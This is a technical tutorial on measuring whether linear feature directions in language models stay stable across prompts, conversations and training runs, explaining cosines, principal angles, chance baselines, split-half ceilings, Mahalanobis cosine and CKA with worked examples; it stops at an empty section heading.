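# Do features in language models keep their directions? Testing stability across prompts, contexts and training runs

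## What it means for a feature to keep its direction

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Interpretability researchers study what trained models compute internally, and they try to work out which properties of the text, or of the model's own state, the activations encode. They call such a property a feature. Their most common working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning one fixed way of moving through the space of possible activations. If "this statement is true" has a direction, a researcher can look for that feature by measuring how far an activation lies along the direction. The researcher can also add some of the direction to the activations to see how the model's output changes, which is called steering.

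Both uses assume that the direction stays the same, and both usually rely on a small sample. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction for "this is a test" from 16 pairs of prompts and then applies it to four other datasets. A safety team that fits a lie detector on short factual questions and runs it on long conversations makes the same assumption. This assumption can fail. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that steering along one direction can change a model's answers in opposite ways at different points of a single conversation. A detector with this problem would still produce scores, and its users couldn't detect the problem from the scores alone.

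### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the design in terms of a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. The activation after layer 20 is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers up to and including layer 20. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

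The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about what this vector contains. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where h is the activation, zᵢ is the value of feature i for the text at hand, and aᵢ is the vector that belongs to that feature. The number of features m can far exceed the number of coordinates, provided that only a few features are active at once.

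In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 alone, and they complain that much of this work does not treat the hypothesis as falsifiable. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, already has counterexamples. For instance, two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. The definition of the feature also matters. In a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from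 "yours" with 99%.

The circle of weekdays also shows why one vector is sometimes too few. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, Tuesday and Sunday share a position along the line through Monday and the centre, and Wednesday and Saturday share another. Keeping all seven days apart and in order requires two directions. The set of all combinations of a few directions is a subspace (here, a plane), and for a feature like this, the question is whether the subspace stays the same.

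### How researchers obtain a direction

The simplest way to find a feature's direction is the difference of means, which requires no training. One averages the activations on examples that have the property, subtracts the average on examples that lack it, and scales the result to length one.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns weights w and an offset b such that w·h + b is positive for examples with the property and negative for the rest. The direction is w. It will usually differ from the difference of means on the same data, because a good classifier gives less weight to coordinates in which the examples vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the two group means differ by (1, 1), and that within each group the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. For bell-shaped groups, the best linear classifier divides each difference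 by the variance along that coordinate, which gives (0.25, 1). That vector is 31° away from (1, 1), even though both directions come from the same data under the same conditions.

The gap matters in practice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three open models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a more basic reason to distinguish the two, which is that a difference of means is a displacement, whereas a probe is a rule for scoring. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns the displacement (1, 1) into (2, 1), but the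 probe (0.25, 1) must become (0.125, 1) to return the same scores. A stability test that fits a probe under one condition and takes a difference of means under the other therefore can't separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the method.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each dictionary entry's vector, called its decoder vector, serves as the direction. The researcher then has to work out what feature, if any, the entry represents by examining the texts on which it is active.

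None of these methods establishes that the model uses the direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which tests this as it searches. It runs the model on a base input and a source input, rotates both activations, copies a few of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the model finish. Training adjusts the rotation until the model outputs what it should if the base input had the source's value of the feature. The copied coordinates then span the feature's subspace. In the standard version, the researcher has to choose by hand how many coordinates to copy, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

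Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" when its score is positive. In the base input, p is false and q is true. In the source input, both are true. Copying p's value from the source to the base should therefore change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron gives a score of −0.26, so the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation before copying gives a score of 0.08, so the answer correctly changes to "true". The network did hold p separately, but along a direction that matched neither neuron.

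### Three findings that go by the name "unstable"

Researchers may mean quite different things when they report that a direction is unstable. Two coordinates are enough to show the differences.

*Recomputing the direction gives a different one.* Suppose that under one prompt wording, true statements average (2, 1) and false ones average (0, 1). The difference-of-means direction is then (1, 0). Under another wording, the averages are (1.6, 1.8) and (0.4, 0.2), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, an angle of 53°. The old rule "true if the first coordinate exceeds 1" still puts both new averages on the correct side, so a probe may well keep working even when the direction changes by a large angle. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this kind of change in ten open models by wrapping identical task text in different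 announcements that the model was, or was not, under evaluation. Directions from the same pair of announcements, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had a cosine of 0.375, or about 68°.

*The direction stays the same while particular statements move along it.* Suppose general true statements sit at (2, 0) and general false ones at (−2, 0), both before and after a long conversation. The direction is (1, 0) both times, with a cosine of exactly 1. Before the conversation, a claim it will discuss sits at (−1.5, 1), on the false side, and the claim's denial sits at (1.5, 1). Afterwards the two have swapped positions. Lampinen and colleagues report this pattern for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, where general questions kept roughly their old positions. A test that compares only the directions fitted to general statements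 would miss the change. But refitting the direction on the disputed claims alone gives (−1, 0), the exact reverse, so the same event looks like a new direction. Which description applies depends on the statements used for refitting, so a result that doesn't report them is hard to interpret.

*Two models can use different coordinates.* Suppose one model represents truth along (1, 0), and a second is identical except that every activation is rotated by 90 degrees. Its truth direction is (0, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0, even though the models differ only by that rotation. Elhage and colleagues had noted that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same axes. In practice the axes are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023)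 found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that trained models do favour some coordinates, and they tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm. This still doesn't guarantee that two runs will give the same feature the same direction.

The remedy is to align the models before comparing their directions, by running both on the same text and fitting the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model. Before alignment, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single fitted rotation, the share of variance it explained was within 0.025 of its usual level. Models of different widths need a more general linear map, which Sadeghi and Becker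 fit on neutral text without labels for the concept. This matters because a map fitted on the labelled examples could create the agreement it is supposed to test.

### The order of a stability test

A test needs a claim specific enough to be proved false. Researchers must specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, as Lee and colleagues ask, and also the condition that will change. For example, "The truth direction is robust" is too vague to test until it is restated as "At this layer of this model, the direction fitted on short science questions is the same when the questions follow a ten-turn conversation."

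The researcher should next fix the layer and the token position, before seeing any agreement scores, because these choices can change the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probe for one model, Nemotron3-49B, was near chance at the last token of the prompt in all but the first few layers, while the other five models gave usable readings there. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out one published recipe, all consistent with its description, and found that the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the resulting score, an order of magnitude more than the choice of model. If the researcher has to use data to choose the layer, it should be separate from the data used to measure agreement. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) studied sentiment directions in English, Hausa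 and Yoruba, choosing their layers on ten topics and measuring agreement on fifteen others.

The researcher then extracts the direction under each condition, using the same method and number of examples, and measures how similar the results are. The researcher uses the cosine for two directions, principal angles for two subspaces, and a score such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) for whole sets of activations.

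A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how low and how high it could have been. The chance baseline is the score that unrelated directions would get. It can be estimated with random vectors, but rerunning the entire procedure with scrambled labels gives a stricter baseline. When Noël did this for a published set of evaluation-awareness scores, the directions from scrambled labels scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.

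The split-half ceiling, at the other end of the scale, estimates the cosine to expect when the underlying direction is the same. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that two finite samples will generally yield a cosine below 1 even then. To estimate the ceiling, one splits the data from a single condition in half, extracts a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between them. Said and colleagues repeated this over 100 random splits, keeping each topic's examples together in one half so that shared subject matter could not inflate the score. At the final token, the ceilings across four models ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 for English and from 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. When two conditions have different ceilings, the square root of their product serves as a joint ceiling. In the worked example in *The Anatomy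 of a Truth Direction* (2026), ceilings of 0.80 and 0.90 give a joint ceiling of about 0.85. The formula assumes that the errors on the two sides are independent, so the joint ceiling is only a guide, and a measured cosine can exceed it.

A direction can have a high ceiling without belonging to the intended feature. In one setting, Said and colleagues found a layer where the agreement was 0.943 but the "sentiment" direction was almost exactly the direction for sentence length.

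Transfer is how well a probe from one condition works under the other, and it doesn't always track the angle between the two directions. In the Yoruba case with an agreement of 0.101, a probe at the same layer still classified sentiment with 62.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) suggests why this can happen. With 64 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, a probe may separate the classes well while its direction remains noisy. Steering needs a separate test, at matched strength. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so that a direction doesn't score better just because it was applied more strongly.

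The wording of the conclusion should reflect all of these numbers. Noël's cosine of 0.375, against a ceiling of 0.9995, supports the conclusion that the extracted direction changes with the framing of the prompt. The same cosine between the English and the weakest Yoruba sentiment directions would not support a similar conclusion, because 28 to 32 pairs of Yoruba sentences do not determine a direction precisely enough to tell whether it has moved.

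## Measuring the angle between two directions or subspaces

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Converting it to an angle with the arccosine is useful because a high cosine can make two directions seem closer than they are. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°, and 0.5 to 60°. The square of the cosine is the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other. For Noël's cosine of 0.375 between framings, that share is 14%.

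Researchers have to decide in advance whether the sign of the cosine matters. A truth direction fitted on labelled statements points from false to true, so a cosine of −0.9 between two truth directions indicates a reversal. Principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, have an arbitrary sign, so only the absolute value of the cosine matters. Taking the absolute value for truth directions would hide reversals like those Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations.

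### Principal angles

A feature such as the day of the week needs a plane, and two planes in a space of thousands of dimensions do not have a single angle between them. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, which *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) defines one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the kth angle. The first angle is 0° if the subspaces share a line, and the first two are 0° if they share a plane.

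Nobody has to carry out this search by hand. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used the standard shortcut to follow nine linguistic tasks, among them part-of-speech tagging and sentiment, through the training of BERT, an early language model from Google. Their probes had one weight vector per class, and the weight vectors of a probe span its subspace. The computation goes as follows:

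1. Replace each set of vectors with an orthonormal basis, meaning unit vectors that are perpendicular to one another and span the same subspace. Write the two bases as the columns of matrices A and B.
2. Compute AᵀB. Its entry in row i and column j is the cosine between the i-th basis vector of A and the j-th of B.
3. Compute the singular values of AᵀB, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Here they lie between 0 and 1.
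4. Take their arccosines. These are the principal angles.

Computing the angle requires only the subspaces, so the two conditions don't need to share any texts. This is one reason Müller-Eberstein and colleagues preferred the angle to correlation methods, which require the same inputs on both sides.

The first step, orthonormalising the vectors, can go wrong without warning. In a two-class probe with one weight vector per class, the two vectors are often almost exact opposites, so together they span little more than a line. Orthonormalising them turns the tiny component off that line, which may be pure noise, into a second basis vector that counts as much as the first. Discarding directions of negligible size before comparing subspaces prevents this.

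As an example, take a space with four axes e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄. Subspace A is the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂. Subspace B is the plane spanned by e₁ turned 30° toward e₃, which is (0.866, 0, 0.5, 0), and e₂ turned 80° toward e₄, which is (0, 0.174, 0, 0.985). Then AᵀB has 0.866 and 0.174 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These are its singular values, so the angles are 30° and 80°. The planes come close to sharing one direction, but their remaining directions are nearly perpendicular.

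The sum and difference of the two vectors used to describe plane B, each scaled to unit length, describe the same plane. With these new vectors, the entries of AᵀB become 0.612 and 0.612 in the first row and 0.123 and −0.123 in the second. Every entry is different, but the singular values are still 0.866 and 0.174. Principal angles depend only on the subspaces, not on the vectors used to describe them.

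### What the summaries hide

Most papers condense the k angles into one number, but they don't all use the same one. The table gives the common measures for the worked example, for a second pair of planes with two equal angles, and for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space (approximate values).

| Summary | Angles of 30° and 80° | Two angles of 51.4° | Random subspaces, k = 16, d = 4,096 |
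|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 30° | 51.4° | 83° |
| Mean angle | 55° | 51.4° | 87° |
| Mean cosine | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.053 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Grassmann distance (square root of the summed squared angles, in radians) | 1.49 | 1.27 | 6.1 |

The mean squared cosine is the same for the first two pairs. Yet if the planes held a circular feature, the first pair would keep one axis of the circle nearly intact and lose the other, while the second would weaken both equally. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* makes the related point that a classifier's error depends less on the chordal distance than on the individual angles. When the subspaces have equal dimension, the chordal distance carries the same information as the mean squared cosine. Using only the smallest angle has the opposite problem, since one shared direction is enough to make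 it small. For k = 16, printing all the angles takes a single line and is usually the better choice.

Papers also define "overlap" differently. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generators, uses it for the mean squared cosine. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which compares answer subspaces in two languages, uses it for the mean cosine. In the worked example, the two definitions give 0.39 and 0.52. The gap is much larger near chance. For 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, an overlap of 0.05 is about 13 times the chance level under the first definition and at the chance level under the second.

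The maximum Grassmann distance between two k-dimensional subspaces is (π/2)√k, which is about 2.2 for planes and 6.3 for k = 16. A distance of 2 is therefore nearly the worst possible for planes but a fairly close match for k = 16. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) accordingly compares its two methods for finding subspaces only at equal k.

### The chance baseline

Two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. To derive this, we can treat one direction as a fixed unit vector u and the other as a random unit vector v, with the axes chosen so that u lies along the first. The squared coordinates of v add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each has an expected value of 1/d. The squared cosine between u and v is the first of these squared coordinates, so its expected value is also 1/d.

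The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, so the squared cosines add up to the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. For random k-dimensional subspaces, each of the k² squared entries has an expected value of 1/d. The squared cosines therefore add up to k²/d on average, and their expected mean is k/d, or about 0.004 for k = 16 and d = 4,096. If the subspaces have different dimensions and the mean is taken over the smaller number of angles, its expected value is the larger dimension divided by d.

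A cosine of 0.3 between single directions is about 19 times the typical chance value in a model of this width. The angle between them is still 73°, and only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The cosine is therefore strong evidence that the two directions have something in common, but not that they are the same direction. Papers that report only the comparison with chance tend to leave this distinction unclear.

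The baseline can also change the interpretation of a low cosine. Tanvir and Zhong looked for 16-dimensional subspaces that carry changes of meaning, using sentences rewritten to preserve or alter their meaning. They compared two methods, one based on how the rewrites shift activations and the other on how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement along each direction. The mean cosine between the two methods' subspaces was 0.064 in Mistral 7B and 0.070 in Llama 3 8B, both open models with 4,096-dimensional activations. Random subspaces would give about 0.053, so two reasonable methods applied to the same sentences found subspaces barely more alike than unrelated ones. Estimation noise doesn't explain this, because each method produced far more similar subspaces when Tanvir and Zhong repeated it on separate rewrites.

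Chance agreement grows quickly with k. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) shows that when two random subspaces each fill half of a large space, their principal angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°, so many are small by chance. If each subspace fills more than half the space, the two must overlap. For example, two 2,500-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share at least 904 dimensions.

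All these figures assume that unrelated directions can point anywhere in the space, but directions in language models are more constrained. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports activations with 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100, because nearly all the variation lies along a small number of directions. If extracted directions were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, a typical chance cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.011, and a cosine of 0.3 would still be unusual but much less surprising.

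*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compares subspaces that distinguish eleven languages with both a random subspace and the directions of highest variance, found without any language labels. A supposed language subspace that beats only the random one may simply contain the directions of highest variance. Rerunning the extraction with scrambled labels, as Noël did, guards against the same mistake.

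### The split-half ceiling

Even when a feature's direction is perfectly stable, the cosine between two estimates of it is limited by how precisely the data determine the direction. As a simple model, suppose the true difference between the two group means has length 1, and the activations within each group have a variance of 0.01 along each of 4,096 coordinates. Averaging over n examples per group leaves an error in the estimated difference with an expected squared length of 2 × 4,096 × 0.01 / n, which is 0.82 for n = 100. In so many dimensions, the errors from two separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so the cosine between the two estimates is about 1 / (1 + 0.82) = 0.55. With 1,000 examples per group, the cosine rises to about 0.92.

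In this model, the ceiling also depends on sample size. Splitting 200 examples per group into halves of 100 gives the 0.55 above, but two new sets of 200 per group would give 0.71. The ceiling from halves is therefore too low for a comparison between conditions that uses all the data. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing, 2r / (1 + r), converts the half-sample figure r into the full-sample one.

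Under the same assumptions, the cosine between an estimated direction and its true direction equals the square root of its ceiling. The measured cosine between two conditions is then roughly the true cosine multiplied by the joint ceiling, √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the two ceilings. Dividing the measured cosine by the joint ceiling therefore estimates the true cosine. For example, a measured cosine of 0.50 with two ceilings of 0.55 suggests a true cosine of about 0.91. This correction is unreliable for poorly determined directions. When both ceilings are near 0.1, as with the weakest Yoruba sentiment direction in the work of Said and colleagues, it multiplies any error in the measured cosine by about ten.

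How much data estimating a direction takes depends heavily on how the examples are built. In Noël's prompts, the shared task text cancels out, and a direction computed from a single item already has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In another group's published prompts, where the wording of the items also varies, the single-item cosine is only 0.138, although directions from halves of the full set have a cosine of 0.931 with each other. These figures measure only the variation that the split randomises. Both halves have the same framing, layer and recipe, so a ceiling of 0.9995 does not show what happens to the direction when one of those changes.

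The procedure for subspaces is the same, but uses principal angles instead of the cosine. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) resampled its examples with replacement, rebuilt its behaviour subspaces each time, and found that they were stable, with similarity far above a random-subspace baseline.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Setting k, the number of dimensions extracted from each condition, too high or too low can make a stable feature look unstable. Suppose two conditions share a plane exactly, but the researcher extracts 16 dimensions from each and the other 14 are noise. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine will be about 0.13, and a perfectly stable feature will look barely preserved. Setting k too low can be worse. If activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, they vary equally along every line through its centre,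 so sampling noise determines the first principal component. With k = 1, two samples from the same circle can give perpendicular directions and a cosine of 0.

Sometimes the problem limits k. The averages of eleven languages differ in at most ten independent ways, so the method in *Beyond Accuracy* that works from these averages can't yield more than ten language directions. More often researchers try a range. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find subspaces that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B uses to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. They tried every k up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition, and kept the value that worked best when they swapped activations between prompts.

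The best k was usually the largest one tried. This does little harm when the goal is to transmit the right month, since a subspace with some unnecessary dimensions can still do that. For a stability test it's a warning sign, because the search doesn't show where the feature ends and there is no reason to expect the extra dimensions to match across conditions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* repeated its comparisons at several values of k. The size of the overlaps changed, but the order of the relationships between its behaviour categories was stable, so its rankings are safer to quote than any single overlap.

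### When variance is concentrated: the Mahalanobis cosine

Plain cosine gives every coordinate the same weight. A probe's scores don't, because a weight on a coordinate that hardly varies has hardly any effect on them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore argue for a cosine that takes the data into account:

MC(u, v) = uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv) )

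Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If all coordinates vary equally and independently, the formula reduces to the plain cosine.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes agree on the first coordinate, where almost all the variation in the data lies, and disagree only on the second. The Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data, so these probes would rank most texts in a similar order.

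This formula uses Σ, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse. Ying and colleagues explain that the distance compares data points, while this formula compares probes, which change in the opposite way when the activations are rescaled, as in the doubling example from Yao and colleagues. Here, doubling the first coordinate and adjusting the probes to return the same scores leaves the Mahalanobis cosine at 0.83 but moves the plain cosine from −0.8 to −0.95. For difference-of-means vectors, using the inverse of Σ makes the result independent of units.

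Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a probe transfers to new data much better than plain cosine does. But it depends on the dataset as well as on the two probes. If the variances in the example were 1 and 100 instead, the same two probes would have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.998. A paper that reports a Mahalanobis cosine therefore has to name the data used to compute Σ, and a change in the value between two conditions may come from the data alone.

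Chance agreement is also higher, because two random probes often both put some weight on the few coordinates that vary most. For random probes, the expected squared value is roughly 1/D, where D is a common measure of effective dimensionality. It equals the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. When D is below 100, typical chance values exceed 0.1. If the dominant coordinate tracks something irrelevant, such as text length, two probes can also agree closely for a reason unrelated to the feature.

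A direction can also have high variance without being important to the model. Tanvir and Zhong matched pairs of rewrites that moved the activation almost equally far, one preserving the sentence's meaning and one changing it. The rewrite that changed the meaning altered the predictions at least twice as much as the other in 24.1% of pairs in Mistral and 5.8% in Llama 3. The Mahalanobis cosine suits questions about a probe's output, but it is a weaker guide to whether steering along two directions would have the same effect.

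### Vectors that write and vectors that read

A feature can have two directions even within one condition. The writing vector is the one the model adds to the activation when the feature is present (aᵢ in the linear representation hypothesis). The reading vector is the one a probe multiplies with the activation to recover the feature's value. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be nearly perpendicular.

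Suppose that, in a four-dimensional space, feature 1 has the writing vector (1, 0, 3, 0) and the reading vector (1, 0, 0, 3), and feature 2 has the writing vector (0, 1, 3, 0) and the reading vector (0, 1, 0, 3). The dot product of feature 1's reading vector with its own writing vector is 1, and with feature 2's writing vector it is 0. The probe for feature 1 therefore recovers that feature's value exactly, whatever the value of feature 2, and the same is true of the probe for feature 2. But the cosine between feature 1's writing and reading vectors is 0.1, an angle of 84°, while the cosine between the two features' writing vectors is 0.9, even though the features are independent.

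This arrangement is odd only because of the 3s. They give all writing vectors a large component along the third coordinate, which no probe reads, and all reading vectors a large component along the fourth, where nothing is written. Garg and colleagues show that the same method works for very large numbers of features and needs few extra coordinates. The number of coordinates grows at the same rate as in their construction where each feature's writing and reading vectors coincide.

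Limiting the lengths of the vectors removes the effect. If no writing or reading vector is longer than γ, and every probe recovers its feature to within an error ε, then the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and a small error, the two vectors must be nearly identical. In the example, the lengths are √10, so the lower bound is 0.1, which equals the cosine found. Scaling the extracted vectors to length one afterwards does not help, because it does not change the angle. The limit must hold at the lengths for which the probe returns the correct value.

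The proof shows that features can be arranged this way, but not that trained models arrange them so. Garg and colleagues point out that SAEs already have both kinds of vector. Each entry has a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which is used to compute how active the entry is from the activation, and researchers have been unsure which of the two is the feature's "true" direction. On this account both are, so a test that compares a decoder vector from one condition with an encoder vector or a probe from another could give a cosine of 0.1 even if nothing had moved.

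### Stable subspaces without stable vectors

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used principal angles to study SAE latents, or dictionary entries, that are active on a large share of all tokens. Training is meant to produce latents that are rarely active, and many researchers suspected that these dense ones were artefacts of training. Sun and colleagues took the published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and collected the latents at each layer that were active on more than 20% of tokens. For every pair of layers, they computed the principal angles between the subspaces that these latents span and reported the median. The comparison needs no alignment step, because all layers share one residual stream.

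Layers 0 to 4 formed one group with similar dense subspaces, with low median angles between them. Layers 10 to 22 formed a second such group, and the last few layers differed sharply from all earlier ones. As a control, Sun and colleagues repeated the computation with 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents per layer, and the median angles were close to 90° for all pairs. The control doesn't exactly match the number of dense latents, which varies by layer, but this hardly matters because even 100 random dimensions out of the model's 2,304 would give a mean squared cosine of only 0.04. A low median still allows up to half of the angles to be large, so some dense directions may change within a group.

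A second experiment tested whether the dense subspace comes from the model or from training the SAE. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues removed the span of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. This is strong evidence that the dense subspace is not an accident of training the SAE.

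The evidence for the individual vectors is weaker. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions that the model uses. If two features rarely occur together, the penalty on active entries is normally lowest when each feature has its own entry. When both are active on most tokens, mixtures of them reconstruct the activations just as well with about the same penalty. One training run might then learn e₁ and e₂, and another might learn (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. The two pairs span the same plane, so all principal angles are 0°, but no vector from one run has a cosine above 0.71 with any vector from the other.

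*Invariant Atoms* (2026) learned sets of directions, which it calls atoms, in seven families of language models, five times each with different seeds. The mean cosine of the principal angles between the spans ranged from 0.809 to 0.890 across the families. For single atoms matched to their closest counterparts, the median cosine ranged from 0.688 to 0.886, and between 24% and 47% of atoms exceeded 0.9. So many close matches would be hard to explain if the runs agreed only on the subspace, so some individual vectors are evidently fixed while others can vary within it. However, all five runs for a given model started from the same principal components, so the agreement might be lower with independent starting points. For SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports unstable vectors with a reproducible span.

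## Comparing whole sets of activations with CKA and related measures

Cosines and principal angles require a feature that the researcher has already chosen, and usually labelled. But a researcher may suspect that a long system prompt rearranges a model's activations without knowing which features it affects. Or the two models being compared may have 2,304 and 4,096 coordinates, in which case the angle between their directions is undefined. The usual approach in these cases is to run the same n inputs under both conditions, collect the activations at one layer, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets are.

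The activations form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. Each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, point out that language models complicate this, because sampled text differs from run to run and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They therefore used fixed prompts and compared only the activations at the final token. The same solution works within one model. To test the effect of a conversation, X can hold the activations at each question's final token without the conversation, and Y can hold the activations at the same tokens after it.

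### How linear CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to avoid matching coordinates. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes the dot product between every pair of inputs, separately for each condition. This gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, read as long vectors:

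CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) )

The same number equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This formula takes less computation when there are more inputs than coordinates. Statisticians have known the quantity as the RV coefficient since 1976.

As an example, take four statements and a two-dimensional activation space, with truth on the first coordinate and sentiment on the second.

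| Statement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True, positive | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| True, negative | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| False, positive | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| False, negative | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Truth is smaller in Y than in X, and sentiment is larger. The first statement's dot products with all four statements are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in X, and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in Y. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other three rows also give 32, for a total of 128. The squared entries in each table of dot products add up to 272, so CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

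Directions with high variance dominate the CKA score. If a condition erased one principal component and changed nothing else, CKA would be √(1 − λ²/S), where λ is the variance along that component and S is the sum of the squared variances along all components. If the component had a tenth of the variance of the largest one, CKA would still exceed 0.99. A feature can therefore vanish while the score barely changes. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which removing low-variance components significantly reduced the accuracy of probes but hardly changed CKA.

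### The alternatives to CKA

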